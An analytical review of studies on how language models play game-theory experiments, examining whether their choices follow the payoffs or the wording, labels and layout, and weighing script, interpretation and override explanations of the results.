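When the game was named, both models chose the option labeled "cooperate" every time, before and after the swap. After the swap this was the selfish option, but their written reasons still cited tit-for-tat. With neutral wording, GPT-4o with reasoning chose the mutually beneficial option in at least 95% of runs in both versions. It could evidently identify that option from the payoffs, but the familiar words interfered when the game was named.

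In its reasoning under the second wording, GPT-4o copied some of the swapped payoffs correctly but still assumed that a defector goes free while a cooperator gets the longest sentence. It was reasoning from the textbook game, so in these runs it failed because it misunderstood the incentives. Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen such assumptions, since GPT-4o adapted in 14 of 20 runs without reasoning and in 7 with it. That difference could be due to chance, and reasoning helped GPT-4o under neutral wording.

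The neutral version changed the story and the units as well as the labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which change led the models to stop giving the textbook answer. The experiment also covered only the first move, so it didn't test whether a model that opened with the wrong option would realize, once its partner retaliated, that it had been the one to defect.

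## Altering the incentives of a familiar game

Rewording a game tests whether a model's choice is invariant to framing, while testing payoff responsiveness requires changing the payoffs so that a different action is best and checking whether the choice changes too.

### A dilemma turned into a Stag Hunt

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) did this with a 16-round prisoner's dilemma in which T, R, P and S were 6, 4, 2 and 1. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, and ran Claude 3.7 and 4 with and without extended reasoning.

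The game had three altered versions. The first kept the payoffs but replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Stag" and "Hare", from the Stag Hunt. The second kept the labels but swapped T and R, so that mutual cooperation paid 6 and defecting on a cooperator paid 4. This made the game a Stag Hunt, where cooperating again has the higher expected payoff if the other player's probability of cooperating is above one third. The third changed both the labels and the payoffs.

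Two copies of a model that always cooperate earn 64 points each with the dilemma's payoffs and 96 with the Stag Hunt's. Two that always defect earn 32 each in either game. However, the published table captioned as changing only the labels shows pairs of copies earning 96 each, which is impossible with the dilemma's payoffs, and in the one captioned as changing both labels and payoffs, such pairs never earn more than 64. The two captions seem to be swapped, so the table here assigns each set of scores to the other condition. It gives each model's average points against a copy of itself, with the simplest prompt.

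| Model | Dilemma | Dilemma payoffs, Stag Hunt labels | Stag Hunt payoffs, dilemma labels | Stag Hunt payoffs and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both modes | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 53 | 66 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 41 | 84 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, extended reasoning | 32 | 33 | 68 | 96 |
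| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 33 | 44 | 47 |

Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 remained stable under the new labels. Georgousis and colleagues also read these models' perfect Stag Hunt scores as "genuine sensitivity to altered incentives", but that doesn't follow. The models cooperated in every round of both games, so their scores rose from 64 to 96 without any change in their moves.

Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning followed the payoffs much better, at least with this prompt. It defected in every round of the dilemma and almost always kept defecting when only the labels changed. When the payoffs made cooperation worthwhile, it cooperated often enough to average 68 points, and with the matching labels it cooperated in every round. With other prompts, its Stag Hunt scores varied widely, and the new labels helped only some of the time.

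DeepSeek R1 mostly defected in both games. Defecting in a Stag Hunt is the best reply to a partner who will probably defect, such as a copy of DeepSeek R1, so this need not mean that it failed to notice the new payoffs. Mistral Large was the least consistent when the labels changed. Against a copy told to think step by step, its average score fell from 60 to 39 points when "Stag" and "Hare" replaced the usual names.

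The swapped captions also undermine a conclusion about how quickly models work out an opponent. Georgousis and colleagues had the models play against simple programs, including one that plays the single-round equilibrium. In the dilemma that program always defects, and Claude 3.5 worked this out by about round two. The paper attributes a delay to around round 14 to the new labels, but that number comes from the game with Stag Hunt payoffs. With only the labels changed, Claude 3.5 still needed about two rounds. Under the Stag Hunt payoffs, the program seems to have randomised, cooperating a third of the time, which would leave no pattern to work out. Against such an opponent a model averages 2.67 points a round whatever it does, or about 43 over the match, and the models' scores cluster around that total.

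The small number of repetitions limits all of these results. Each pairing ran five times, or twice when the model chose its move by majority vote among several sampled answers. Another of the programs always made the best reply to the model's previous move, which in a Stag Hunt means copying it. Against this program, Claude 3.5 averaged 59 points with a standard deviation of 34. Those figures would fit two matches in which both sides cooperated and earned 96, and three in which they got stuck defecting and earned about 35. In that case, one match going the other way would have moved the average by about 12 points.

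### Rock-paper-scissors with one expensive pairing

Georgousis and colleagues also altered rock-paper-scissors. Normally the winner gains 1 point and the loser loses 1, and the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. In their changed-payoff variant, Rock against Paper is worth 3 points instead of 1.

To find the new equilibrium, suppose the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Rock then earns s − 3p on average, Paper earns 3r − s, and Scissors earns p − r. In equilibrium all three must be equal, which happens only when r and p are 1/5 and s is 3/5, so a player who can't be exploited plays Scissors 60% of the time.

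Georgousis and colleagues expected players to favour the actions with larger rewards. That is a natural expectation, but it does not describe the equilibrium. Paper wins the large prize only against Rock, which a careful player rarely risks. Favouring Paper makes sense only against an opponent who still uses the ordinary solution, an even mix of the three actions. Against that mix, always playing Paper gains an average of two thirds of a point per round, or 16 points over the 24 rounds played.

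Many models stayed close to the even mix after the change, and the stronger Claude models adapted best. Scores from games between copies of a model don't show how well it adapted, because one copy's gain is the other's loss and the average has to be near zero. How often each model chose each move is better evidence, and it suggests that many models kept using the solution to the ordinary game after it was no longer correct.

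When the new rules only permuted the names, so that Scissors beat Rock and Rock beat Paper, Claude 3.7 and 4 stayed stable. Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek R1 became less consistent.

### Changes of form and changes of content

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a larger experiment that varied both the presentation and the payoffs. The software, called SILICA, puts groups of model-driven players, or agents, through five experiments with published human results. Four of them had payoff changes designed to make the well-known result unprofitable:

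| Game | Usual rule | Changed-payoff variant |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 | Cooperating pays more in every round, whatever the other does |
| Ultimatum game over 100 points | Rejecting an offer leaves the responder with nothing | Rejecting an offer pays the responder 40 |
| 11–20 game: request a number from 11 to 20 and receive it | A bonus of 20 for asking exactly one less than the other player | The bonus goes to a player who asks for more |
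| Naming game: 24 agents meet in pairs and each proposes one of ten names | Matching pays | Mismatching pays |

The fifth is a four-player public goods game. The battery also includes the ultimatum game, a dictator game and a trust game.

All twelve models were open and small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. Seven were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The work is therefore cheap to repeat, but the results don't show how the strongest current systems behave. Only one model, R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek R1, was trained in extended reasoning, and it completed only part of the test battery.

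Bin Tareaf separates two kinds of change to a prompt. A re-rendering gives the model the same information in another form, for example by listing the two actions in the opposite order, laying out the persona as a table, or telling the history as a story. A content change alters the information itself, such as by introducing a selfish persona, a shorter memory, a larger group or morally loaded names for the actions. In the three games with enough runs for a statistical test, content changes significantly changed behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, and re-renderings did so in 8 of 71.

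About half the content changes mattered, compared with one in nine re-renderings. A model told to be selfish has a reason to play differently, so the figure for content changes is not a failure rate. The "content" category also includes a lower sampling temperature, which gives the model no information, and an instruction to reason step by step, which adds no fact about the game.

The 8 re-renderings are failures of invariance. Their share is hard to interpret precisely, because Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run gave the same result, and because ten runs per changed prompt will detect only fairly large differences. Some of the differences were enormous:

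- Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the dilemma by 58 points, from 85% to about 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40 points.
- Setting out the persona as a table instead of a sentence stopped Phi-3 from forming a naming convention. It had done so in 90% of runs and now did so in none.
- The same change of layout raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions to the public good by 21% of the endowment.

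Robinson and Burden found that larger models changed their choice with the order of the options in 15% to 21% of stories, so the problem isn't limited to small models. Still, 58 points is far more than they found on average.

Step-by-step reasoning had one of the largest effects among the content changes. It took Qwen3-8B from cooperating in every round to cooperating in almost none, even though the incentives hadn't changed. A researcher who reported only one of the two settings would have described the model as either always cooperating or almost always defecting.

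### Plain, moral and risky wordings of one dilemma

The line between form and content is partly a matter of judgment, and two related papers from another team draw it differently. Ye and colleagues treat the wording of the game as part of its form, as does *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the fuller version of their study. Both compared three wordings of the same ten-round dilemma: the plain one, the moral one about cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, and a risk wording that describes cooperating as "safer but vulnerable" and defecting as "riskier but potentially higher reward".

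Bin Tareaf counts similar moral and risk wordings as content because they add a judgment about the actions. That seems right, and the judgment in the risk wording is also false. A defector in this game gets at least 1 point while a cooperator may get 0, so defecting has both the better worst case and the higher maximum payoff. The risk wording therefore gives the model wrong information about the payoffs, even though the correct numbers appear a few lines later.

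*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* reports the largest gap in cooperation between any two wordings of the instruction to play strategically, and the largest gap between any two layouts of it. Both players are copies of the same model.

| Model | Wording of the game | Layout of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.3 points | 75.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 (not significant) | 36.0 |
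| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

For three of the four models, layout mattered far more than wording. Bin Tareaf's totals would suggest the opposite, since a table or a bulleted list adds nothing to the rules. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the persona in prose and 23% of the time with a bulleted list.

The two personas differ slightly in wording. The prose version ends with a clause about "staying competitive", while the list gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, which may make competition more prominent. It is still hard to believe that this difference would produce a 75-point gap in a careful reader's responses.

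GPT-5.2's 98% cooperation rate also helps to explain how wording affected it. Ye and colleagues found that the moral wording tended to raise cooperation above the plain and risk wordings. But GPT-5.2 could hardly cooperate more than 98% of the time, so if it cooperated at a similar rate under the plain wording in this comparison, most of the 19-point gap must come from the risk wording lowering cooperation. That would fit a model that took the description of the actions at face value, though a drop is odd because the risk wording presents cooperation as the safe choice.

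To see how much of the gap comes from two copies reacting to each other, the team also matched each model against four fixed programs, such as one that always defects. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against the programs and by 75 against a copy of itself. Playing against a copy also enlarged the effect in Claude and Gemini but reduced it in DeepSeek. Much of GPT-5.2's 75-point gap therefore seems to come from the copies answering each other's retaliation, and the change in how it plays a given opponent is closer to a third of that size.

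### When refusing an offer pays 40

The ultimatum game in SILICA requires more of a model than the dilemma does, because the model must compare two numbers to find the best choice. In the usual game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so a responder who wants points accepts any positive offer. People often refuse offers below about a third of the total, apparently because they find them insulting.

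In the changed-payoff variant, the responder gets 40 points for refusing an offer. A responder who wants the most points should therefore refuse any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it. At exactly 40, both choices give the same number of points.

The variant doesn't work well if a model plays both proposer and responder. A responder applying the human threshold and one applying the correct threshold both refuse an offer of 20 and accept an offer of 50. They respond differently only to offers between roughly 30 and 40, and seven of nine models never made themselves an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed schedule of offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, which every responder faced under both rules.

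Only R1-Distill behaved as the payoffs require. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Over the whole schedule, 98% of its decisions matched the new payoffs, compared with 61% for the median model.

The thresholds of five other models appear below. A threshold of 30, for instance, means that the model refused 30 and accepted 33.

| Model | Threshold when refusing pays 0 | Threshold when refusing pays 40 |
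|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 |

The first two models moved in the right direction, but Bin Tareaf counts both as falling short. That may be too strict for Qwen2.5-7B. If its threshold of 40 means that it refused 40 and accepted 45, it lost nothing, since refusing an offer of 40 also pays 40. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral moved in the wrong direction, refusing less even though refusing now paid more.

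An average rejection rate would have hidden most of these differences between models. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both rules, including offers of 10 when refusing paid 40. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 refused nearly everything in the usual game, where refusing never pays. If they had done the same in the new variant, they would have looked as if they understood the value of refusing.

Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the usual game. When refusing paid 40, it adopted a threshold of 30, close to the one people use, so it gave up 7 points by accepting 33 and 3 points by accepting 37. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised threshold, which the model recalled from accounts of human experiments instead of working out from the payoff for refusing.

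One weakness of this explanation is that the human results come from the usual game, so a memorised threshold ought to appear there first, and it didn't. A mild concern for the proposer would also produce the observed cutoff. Suppose a responder puts weight w on the proposer's points, and the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal. Accepting an offer of x is then worth x + w(100 − x), and refusing is worth 40. With w at 0.12, accepting 30 is worth 38.4 and accepting 33 is worth 41.0, so this responder refuses 30 and accepts 33. In the usual game, where refusing is worth nothing, it accepts every offer. Qwen3-32B's lack of a threshold may mean that it did the same.

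This explanation is only a possibility, because it requires the weight to lie in a narrow range, between about 0.10 and 0.14. Repeating the schedule with refusals worth 20 or 60 would settle whether the cutoff is memorised. A memorised cutoff should stay near 30, while a responder who compares payoffs should shift it.

The same reasoning makes Qwen3-8B harder to judge. A responder who gives the proposer's points at least a third of the weight of its own should accept even an offer of 10, because the pair then shares 100 points instead of 40. Qwen3-8B also cooperated in every round of the dilemma and gave its whole endowment to the public good. But it stopped cooperating when the prompt asked for reasoning, so a stable concern for others probably doesn't explain its behavior.

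R1-Distill's success suggests that training in reasoning helps a model respond to the payoffs it is given, but one small model isn't enough to establish that. Testing the Qwen3 models with their optional reasoning mode on would have been a useful comparison, but Bin Tareaf switched it off.

### Recognising the experiment, and defecting in the last round

If models recalled famous experiments instead of reading the payoffs, those that could name the experiment should play differently from those that couldn't. Bin Tareaf asked each model, outside the game, whether it could name the experiment from the instructions. The answers did not predict any of the behaviour. With only twelve models, the test could easily have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

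However, a model can follow a familiar script without being able to name its source. In the dilemma variant where cooperating always earns more points, Qwen3-32B never defected in rounds one to nine, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the last round makes sense in an ordinary repeated dilemma, but here it loses points. Three of the ten models Bin Tareaf could test did something similar. This is a clearer sign of a borrowed habit than the threshold at 30, because neither self-interest nor concern for the other player gives a reason to defect in the last round.

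The other results from that variant are less informative, because five models already cooperated in every round of the usual dilemma and did not need to adjust when cooperation became the dominant choice. The same is true of the models that scored 96 in the Stag Hunt.

### Fines that lowered contributions

Bin Tareaf's public goods game adds an incentive without removing any. Each of four agents gets 20 points a round, and every point put in the pot returns 0.4 points to each member. In one version, an agent can then spend 1 point to deduct 3 from another agent. This option raises contributions in human experiments.

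The option to buy fines lowered the models' final-round contributions in four of the nine cases that Bin Tareaf could compare, by as much as 53% of the endowment. The more a model spent on fines, the further its contributions tended to fall. Two Qwen3 models never bought a fine, and their contributions didn't change.

Whether this shows a misunderstanding depends on whom the agents fined. If they fined generous players as often as stingy ones, contributing more would not have protected a player from fines, and cutting back would have been a sensible response to poorly targeted fines.

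The models also differed from people in other ways. In the first round, eight of the eleven models matched the human average contribution of about half the endowment, but none matched the low contributions people make by round ten, and only one model's contributions clearly fell over the game. In the dilemma, no model cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%. Most cooperated more than 70% of the time, and two cooperated 7% of the time or less. The human figures come mainly from Western university participants, but a different human sample would be unlikely to reproduce rates of exactly 0% or 100%.

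### A naming convention that looked memorised

A result from SILICA is also a reason for caution about explanations of this kind. In the naming game, agents who meet in random pairs earn points by proposing the same name, and the program records a convention when at least 95% of the last 50 meetings match. Six models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest the program could detect one. In the five cases with a full record, the agents matched in all of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. Random choices among the ten names would match one time in ten.

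Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents were recalling an answer rather than negotiating one. But all the agents had seen the names in the same order, and when the program couldn't read a reply, it filled in the first name on the list. Agents that simply picked names from the top of the list would have agreed just as fast.

Bin Tareaf therefore gave every agent its own random ordering and made the fallback a random name. The five models still converged, each on a single name, but they now needed 75 to 129 meetings. Qwen2.5-7B took 14 to 24 times as long as before and converged in only two of three runs. The fixed order had hidden a process of adjustment in which the agents started with a shared preference for certain names and then reached agreement through their meetings. They still agreed at least twice as fast as agents in a standard simulation who start with no preferences.

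Bin Tareaf reports that the tendency to form conventions was "not reversed" when the naming game rewarded mismatches instead of matches, and counts this in favour of the finding's robustness. If this means that the agents kept agreeing, they failed the half of the test that checks whether they respond to payoffs. Agents who earn points by differing should spread their choices over the ten names, which would give them a mismatch in nine meetings out of ten.

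## Three explanations of the sensitivity, tested against the results

A model that cooperates with a friend and defects against a rival executive may not have worked out what the points imply. Or it may have worked this out and then either taken the friendship into account or followed a habit. These three explanations predict different results in other experiments.

Under the script explanation, the model matches the prompt to familiar text from its training and gives the answer that usually follows. It doesn't represent the incentives, so it should do well on textbook games and badly when the payoffs change but the familiar wording stays.

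According to the interpretation explanation, the model represents the incentives but also treats the description as information about what its partner will probably do or what it should care about. If so, its choices should shift in the direction that information justifies, and should not change when a new presentation carries no information.

Under the override explanation, the model works out which move earns it the most points, but a disposition acquired in training pushes it to a different answer. If so, its activations or written reasoning should contain traces of that move even when it chooses another.

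### What trust in a friend can justify

Lorè and Heydari's friends story is a good test of the interpretation explanation because it raised GPT-4's cooperation to nearly 100% in all four games. A story about friends could reasonably change the model's belief about its partner.

Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 10p + 2(1 − p) on average and defecting earns 5p + 3(1 − p). Cooperating therefore earns 6p − 1 points more on average, so it has the higher expected payoff when p is above 1/6. The table gives the same calculation for each game, next to GPT-4's cooperation rates under the business and friends stories.

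| Game | Gain from cooperating | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.9 | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Delight | 1 + 4p | 1.4 | 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt | 6p − 1 | −0.4 | 4.4 | 81.7% | 99.7% |
| Snowdrift | 1 − 6p | 0.4 | −4.4 | 0% | 99.0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 − 4p | −1.4 | −4.6 | 0% | 98.7% |

A player who trusts a friend more than a rival executive has good reason to cooperate more with the friend in the Stag Hunt, and GPT-4 did. In Snowdrift, the same trust is a reason to cooperate less, because a player who expects the other to cooperate earns 10 points by defecting and 5 by cooperating. Yet GPT-4 went from never cooperating with the rival executive to almost always cooperating with the friend, and LLaMa-2's cooperation rate rose from 14% to 93%.

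GPT-4 could have been right to cooperate in Snowdrift if it expected its friend to defect more than five times in six. But a player with that belief should defect in the Stag Hunt. To justify both choices, GPT-4 would have to expect a friend to defect in Snowdrift but cooperate in the Stag Hunt, which would be strange.

No belief about the partner justifies cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting earns 5 more points than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 1 more if the partner defects. Expecting the partner to cooperate even strengthens the reason to defect. Beliefs about the partner can therefore account for the smallest of GPT-4's three shifts but not the two large ones.

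### What caring about a friend can justify

The story could also change the weight w that the model gives the other player's points, where w = 1 means they count as much as its own. In the dilemma, if the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 5 + 5w and defecting is worth 10 + 2w. Cooperating is better only when w is above 5/3, so the model would have to weight a friend's points well above its own.

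At w = 1 the player wants the highest joint total. In this dilemma the total is highest, at 12 points, when one player defects and the other cooperates, so this player wants to do the opposite of its friend. It cooperates only if it thinks the friend will cooperate less than three quarters of the time. The threshold is the same in Snowdrift, where the mixed outcome totals 13 points. A generous player who expects its friend to cooperate more often than that should therefore defect in both games, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's behavior.

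A dislike of unequal results is a better explanation. In a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, players want money but also want to keep the gap between themselves and others small. Suppose a player loses β points of satisfaction for every point by which it finishes ahead. Defecting on a cooperator in the dilemma yields 10 points and a lead of 8, so it is worth 10 − 8β. Cooperating is worth 5, which is more if β is above 5/8. In Snowdrift the lead is 7, so β must be above 5/7.

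A player with β above 5/7 who is confident that its friend will cooperate should therefore cooperate in all four games, as GPT-4 did. If β is 0.8 and the player doesn't mind falling behind, cooperating in the dilemma is the better choice once the probability p that the friend cooperates exceeds about 0.42.

This saves the interpretation explanation only if the friendship story made GPT-4 dislike inequality. A constant dislike can't explain the results, because GPT-4 never cooperated in Snowdrift or the dilemma as a chief executive. The story could have had that effect, since people treat friends more fairly than business rivals, and the prompt told the model to do what was best for the friendship. But the calculation shows only that some sensible player could have made these choices, and is no evidence that GPT-4 reasoned this way.

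### Preferences over the words themselves

Concern for the other player could explain why a model responds differently to a friend than to a rival, but it can't explain a response to renaming "Cooperate" as "Circle", because the other player stays the same. The interpretation explanation can account for that response only if the words themselves may matter to a player.

Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, argue that frames matter to people. Most economic theories of generosity, including Fehr and Schmidt's model, are outcome-based, meaning that a person's satisfaction depends only on who is involved and how much money each person gets. These theories explain many familiar findings, such as people giving money away or refusing insulting offers, but Capraro and colleagues collect several findings that the theories can't explain.

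The economist John List ran a dictator game in which dictators had 10 dollars, recipients had 5, and dictators could pass on up to 5 dollars. About 70% gave something, and the most common gift was 2.50. When he added an option to take a dollar from the recipient, the most common choice became giving nothing, though only 20% took the dollar. Every gift was still available on the same terms, so a fixed ranking of money outcomes can't explain why some people stopped giving.

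Wording alone can also change people's choices. People are more likely to turn down a low offer if the option is called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than if it is called "reducing the proposer's payoff". When choosing between an equal division and a larger but unequal total, they lean towards equality if the options are called more and less fair, and towards the larger total if the options are called more and less generous.

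The clearest demonstration is a dictator game in *The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019). Each of 567 people decided whether they or a stranger got 50 cents. The instructions differed only in the verb, so some people chose between stealing and not stealing, others between giving and not giving, and so on for six verbs. When keeping the money was called "stealing", 29.5% let the stranger have it, compared with 5% when letting the stranger have it was called "boosting". The recipient had no move to make, so beliefs about the recipient's behavior couldn't have caused the difference.

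Capraro and Vanzo then had 221 other people rate how right or wrong each action sounded. People had given the money away more often when the moral gap between the two descriptions was wider. Capraro and Vanzo conclude that people weigh the moral difference between the actions against what the better action costs. But most of the effect came from "steal", and the verbs in between produced differences too small to distinguish from chance.

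The separate ratings matter because, if any wording can change what a player wants, the theory can fit any result. It makes predictions only when someone rates the wording independently of the choices. In their later paper on game theory and AI, Capraro and colleagues propose doing this automatically. They had GPT-4 score how positive it was to keep all, half or none of the money, based on the wording of 61 sets of dictator-game instructions, and report that the scores helped to predict how much people gave.

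Judging by that result, GPT-4 can pick up the moral tone of a label about as people do, so a label such as "Defect" could affect its choices for the same reason that "steal" affected people's. This explanation is untested for the renaming experiments, because the researchers didn't have the models rate the names.

### Beliefs or preferences in human players

Whether names like "Community Game" work in the same way as the word "steal" is a separate question. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reviews eleven experiments on the names of games. The effect of the friendly name ranged from 35 points more cooperation to 9 points less. In the largest two-player experiment, with 448 people, the friendly name raised cooperation by 18.5 points.

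The effect of the name disappeared in a version of the same experiment where one player moved first and the other saw the move before replying. The second player didn't have to guess what the partner would do, so if the name had changed what people wanted, it should still have changed their replies. It seems instead to have changed what they expected their partner to do. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* also supports this explanation.

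Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019) tested this with another kind of wording in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*. In their dilemma, each of two players had 100 tokens. One group chose how many of their own tokens to pass to the other player, and the other group chose how many of the other player's tokens to move to themselves. Tokens passed to the other player or left with them doubled in value, so the two versions offered the same payoffs. The instructions did not use the words "give" and "take".

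People cooperated more than twice as much in the giving version and expected more cooperation from their partners. In a matching dictator game, where the partner had no move, the version made no significant difference. However, people stated their expectations after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit their choices. With 96 dictators, the estimate for the dictator game was also too imprecise to rule out an effect of 20 points.

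These findings are reasonably consistent with each other. A title or a direction of transfer mostly changes what people expect of each other, and a word like "steal" changes what they are willing to do. But *Accounting for preferences and beliefs* measured 188 people's concern for others in advance and found that it predicted their contributions most strongly under the Community name and poorly under the Wall Street name. The name may also have affected how far people acted on a preference they already had.

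Models don't fit the human pattern for titles. If a friendly story had worked on GPT-4 by making it expect more cooperation from the other player, the story would have lowered GPT-4's own cooperation in Snowdrift. The comparison that separated the two causes in people would be easy to run on a model. Pal and colleagues already asked models how they would reply to each possible move, and an experimenter could ask the same question under the business and friends stories.

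### What recognizing a game explains

The best evidence for the script explanation comes from cases where the model's answer fits the familiar game instead of the one it was given. In Ong's work, GPT-4o chose the selfish option because that option was named "cooperate", and it cited tit-for-tat as a reason. Qwen3-32B defected in the last round of a game in which cooperating always gave a higher payoff.

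*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), the new version of the renaming study, adds a case. The table shows how often each model cooperated at the five steps of the paper's ladder.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No hint about the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
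| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, payoffs doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| As above, with Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Llama 8B had apparently learned to defect in any game called a Prisoner's Dilemma, although it had looked like the one model that worked out the equilibrium. It stopped defecting reliably when the name was removed, even though the payoffs were identical. Removing the name and also changing the payoffs from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 11, 7, 3 and 1 took it from almost never cooperating to always cooperating.

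Recognition did not have this effect on the larger models, which cooperated whether or not the game was named. In other studies, too, recognizing the game did not determine how models played. Robinson and Burden's models were about as variable in stories that the models themselves identified as a prisoner's dilemma, and Bin Tareaf found no link between a model's ability to name an experiment and how it played.

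Part of the conflict may come from assuming that recognizing a game always has the same effect. Textbooks recommend defecting in a single round and cooperating over many rounds, so two models can recognize the same game and recall opposite advice. A model can also follow a pattern that it can't name. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, noticed that words such as "opponent", "cooperate" and "strategies" set off memorized scenarios in their models, and removed those words from the prompts. They give no figures for this, but it fits the ladder results, where the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" affected the larger models more than the title did.

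The script explanation fails for the strongest recent models when games are presented as bare payoffs. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 distinguished Cobben and colleagues' dilemmas from Chicken using only the payoffs. Because the payoffs varied from game to game, a model would have had to compare them even to know which script to use.

### Tracking the payoffs across 121 games

Cera Palatsi and colleagues studied this on a larger scale, using people as the benchmark. They reused an experiment that Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues had run with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. The payoff was always 10 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. The payoff for cooperating with a defector, S, ranged from 0 to 10, and the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, T, ranged from 5 to 15. The resulting 121 games include all four of Lorè and Heydari's types.

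The original experiment sorted its players by the simple rule that each seemed to follow:

- 30% cooperated when S was at least as large as T, so that a cooperator never finished behind
- 21% cooperated when S was above 5, which avoids the worst result
- 20% cooperated when T was below 10, which goes for the best result
- 17% always cooperated
- 12% showed no pattern

If the last group cooperated half the time, these rules imply a cooperation rate of 23% in the dilemmas, about 43% in the Stag Hunts and Snowdrifts, and 64% or 94% in the games where cooperating is dominant, depending on whether S is below T. So people's choices would follow the payoffs closely even though hardly anyone worked out an equilibrium. GPT-4's choices when playing a chief executive also fit the rule of going for the best result.

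Three small open models played all 121 games, 20 times each. Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with the human rates, compared with 0.78 for the equilibrium predictions. Qwen2.5 7B was closer to the equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93. Mistral 7B resembled neither and mostly cooperated when T was below 10.

Most of the 121 games belong to the four familiar types, but the prompts did not include the types' names, and the options were labelled A and B. A model could tell the types apart only by comparing the payoffs, so recalling a famous example would not have been enough. The result is the best evidence that even small models can respond to payoffs over a wide range, and that their errors can resemble human errors.

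When Llama had to answer with a single letter, however, its choices were close to random. The human pattern emerged only after Cera Palatsi and colleagues told the model to compare the payoffs step by step and had Qwen reject replies with faulty logic, so that Llama had to play again. They also picked the versions of these instructions that produced the most cooperation where S is at least as large as T, which is where people cooperate most. Some of the resemblance therefore comes from this tuning. Llama also played 320 further games, and its predictions for those have not yet been tested on people.

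This matters for the other experiments because Lorè and Heydari, Han and colleagues, and the renaming ladder all relied on one-word or one-letter answers. A model that can follow the payoffs when it writes out the comparison may rely mostly on the wording when it has to answer at once. The script explanation can therefore hold even for a model that is able to compute payoffs.

### An override that comes and goes

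The override explanation needs evidence that the model made a calculation and didn't use it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos offered the surge towards "Cooperate" in Llama 8B's late layers as a sign of this. Their newer results make it look less likely that the surge causes the model's choices.

The surge appeared with every prompt that used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the final reading for cooperating was always between 36% and 39%, yet Llama 8B's actual cooperation on those prompts ranged from 2% to 100%. The model also cooperated almost throughout in two neutral dilemmas when it always picked its most likely answer, although neither produced a late surge. The readings needn't match play perfectly, because they come from different prompts, with invented histories and a request for reasoning, but a mechanism that controls the choice should match better than this.

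Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also report that the final reading matches how three models play when they reason first, but this rests on a mistake. They list Llama 70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, whereas a distance of 0 means that both copies always defected. Llama 70B's final reading was 82% for cooperating, but with written reasoning it practically never cooperated. They have also withdrawn their earlier probe results on the equilibrium move because those mixed data from two versions of their code, so those results are no longer evidence for or against an override.

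The better evidence is still that the larger models defect more when they reason in writing, and this result now comes from ten runs per model. But the ladder removed the hint about the equilibrium only for one-word answers, so it is unclear whether the models would reason their way to defection without the hint.

In matches between different models, the three larger models cooperated with one another for all 50 rounds, but every match against Llama 8B turned to defection. The distances, between 0.07 and 0.09, leave room for only about two or three cooperative moves by the larger model. A fixed pull towards the word "Cooperate" wouldn't disappear so quickly. The larger models were responding to the history and meeting defection with defection, which is sensible in a repeated game and also standard textbook advice.

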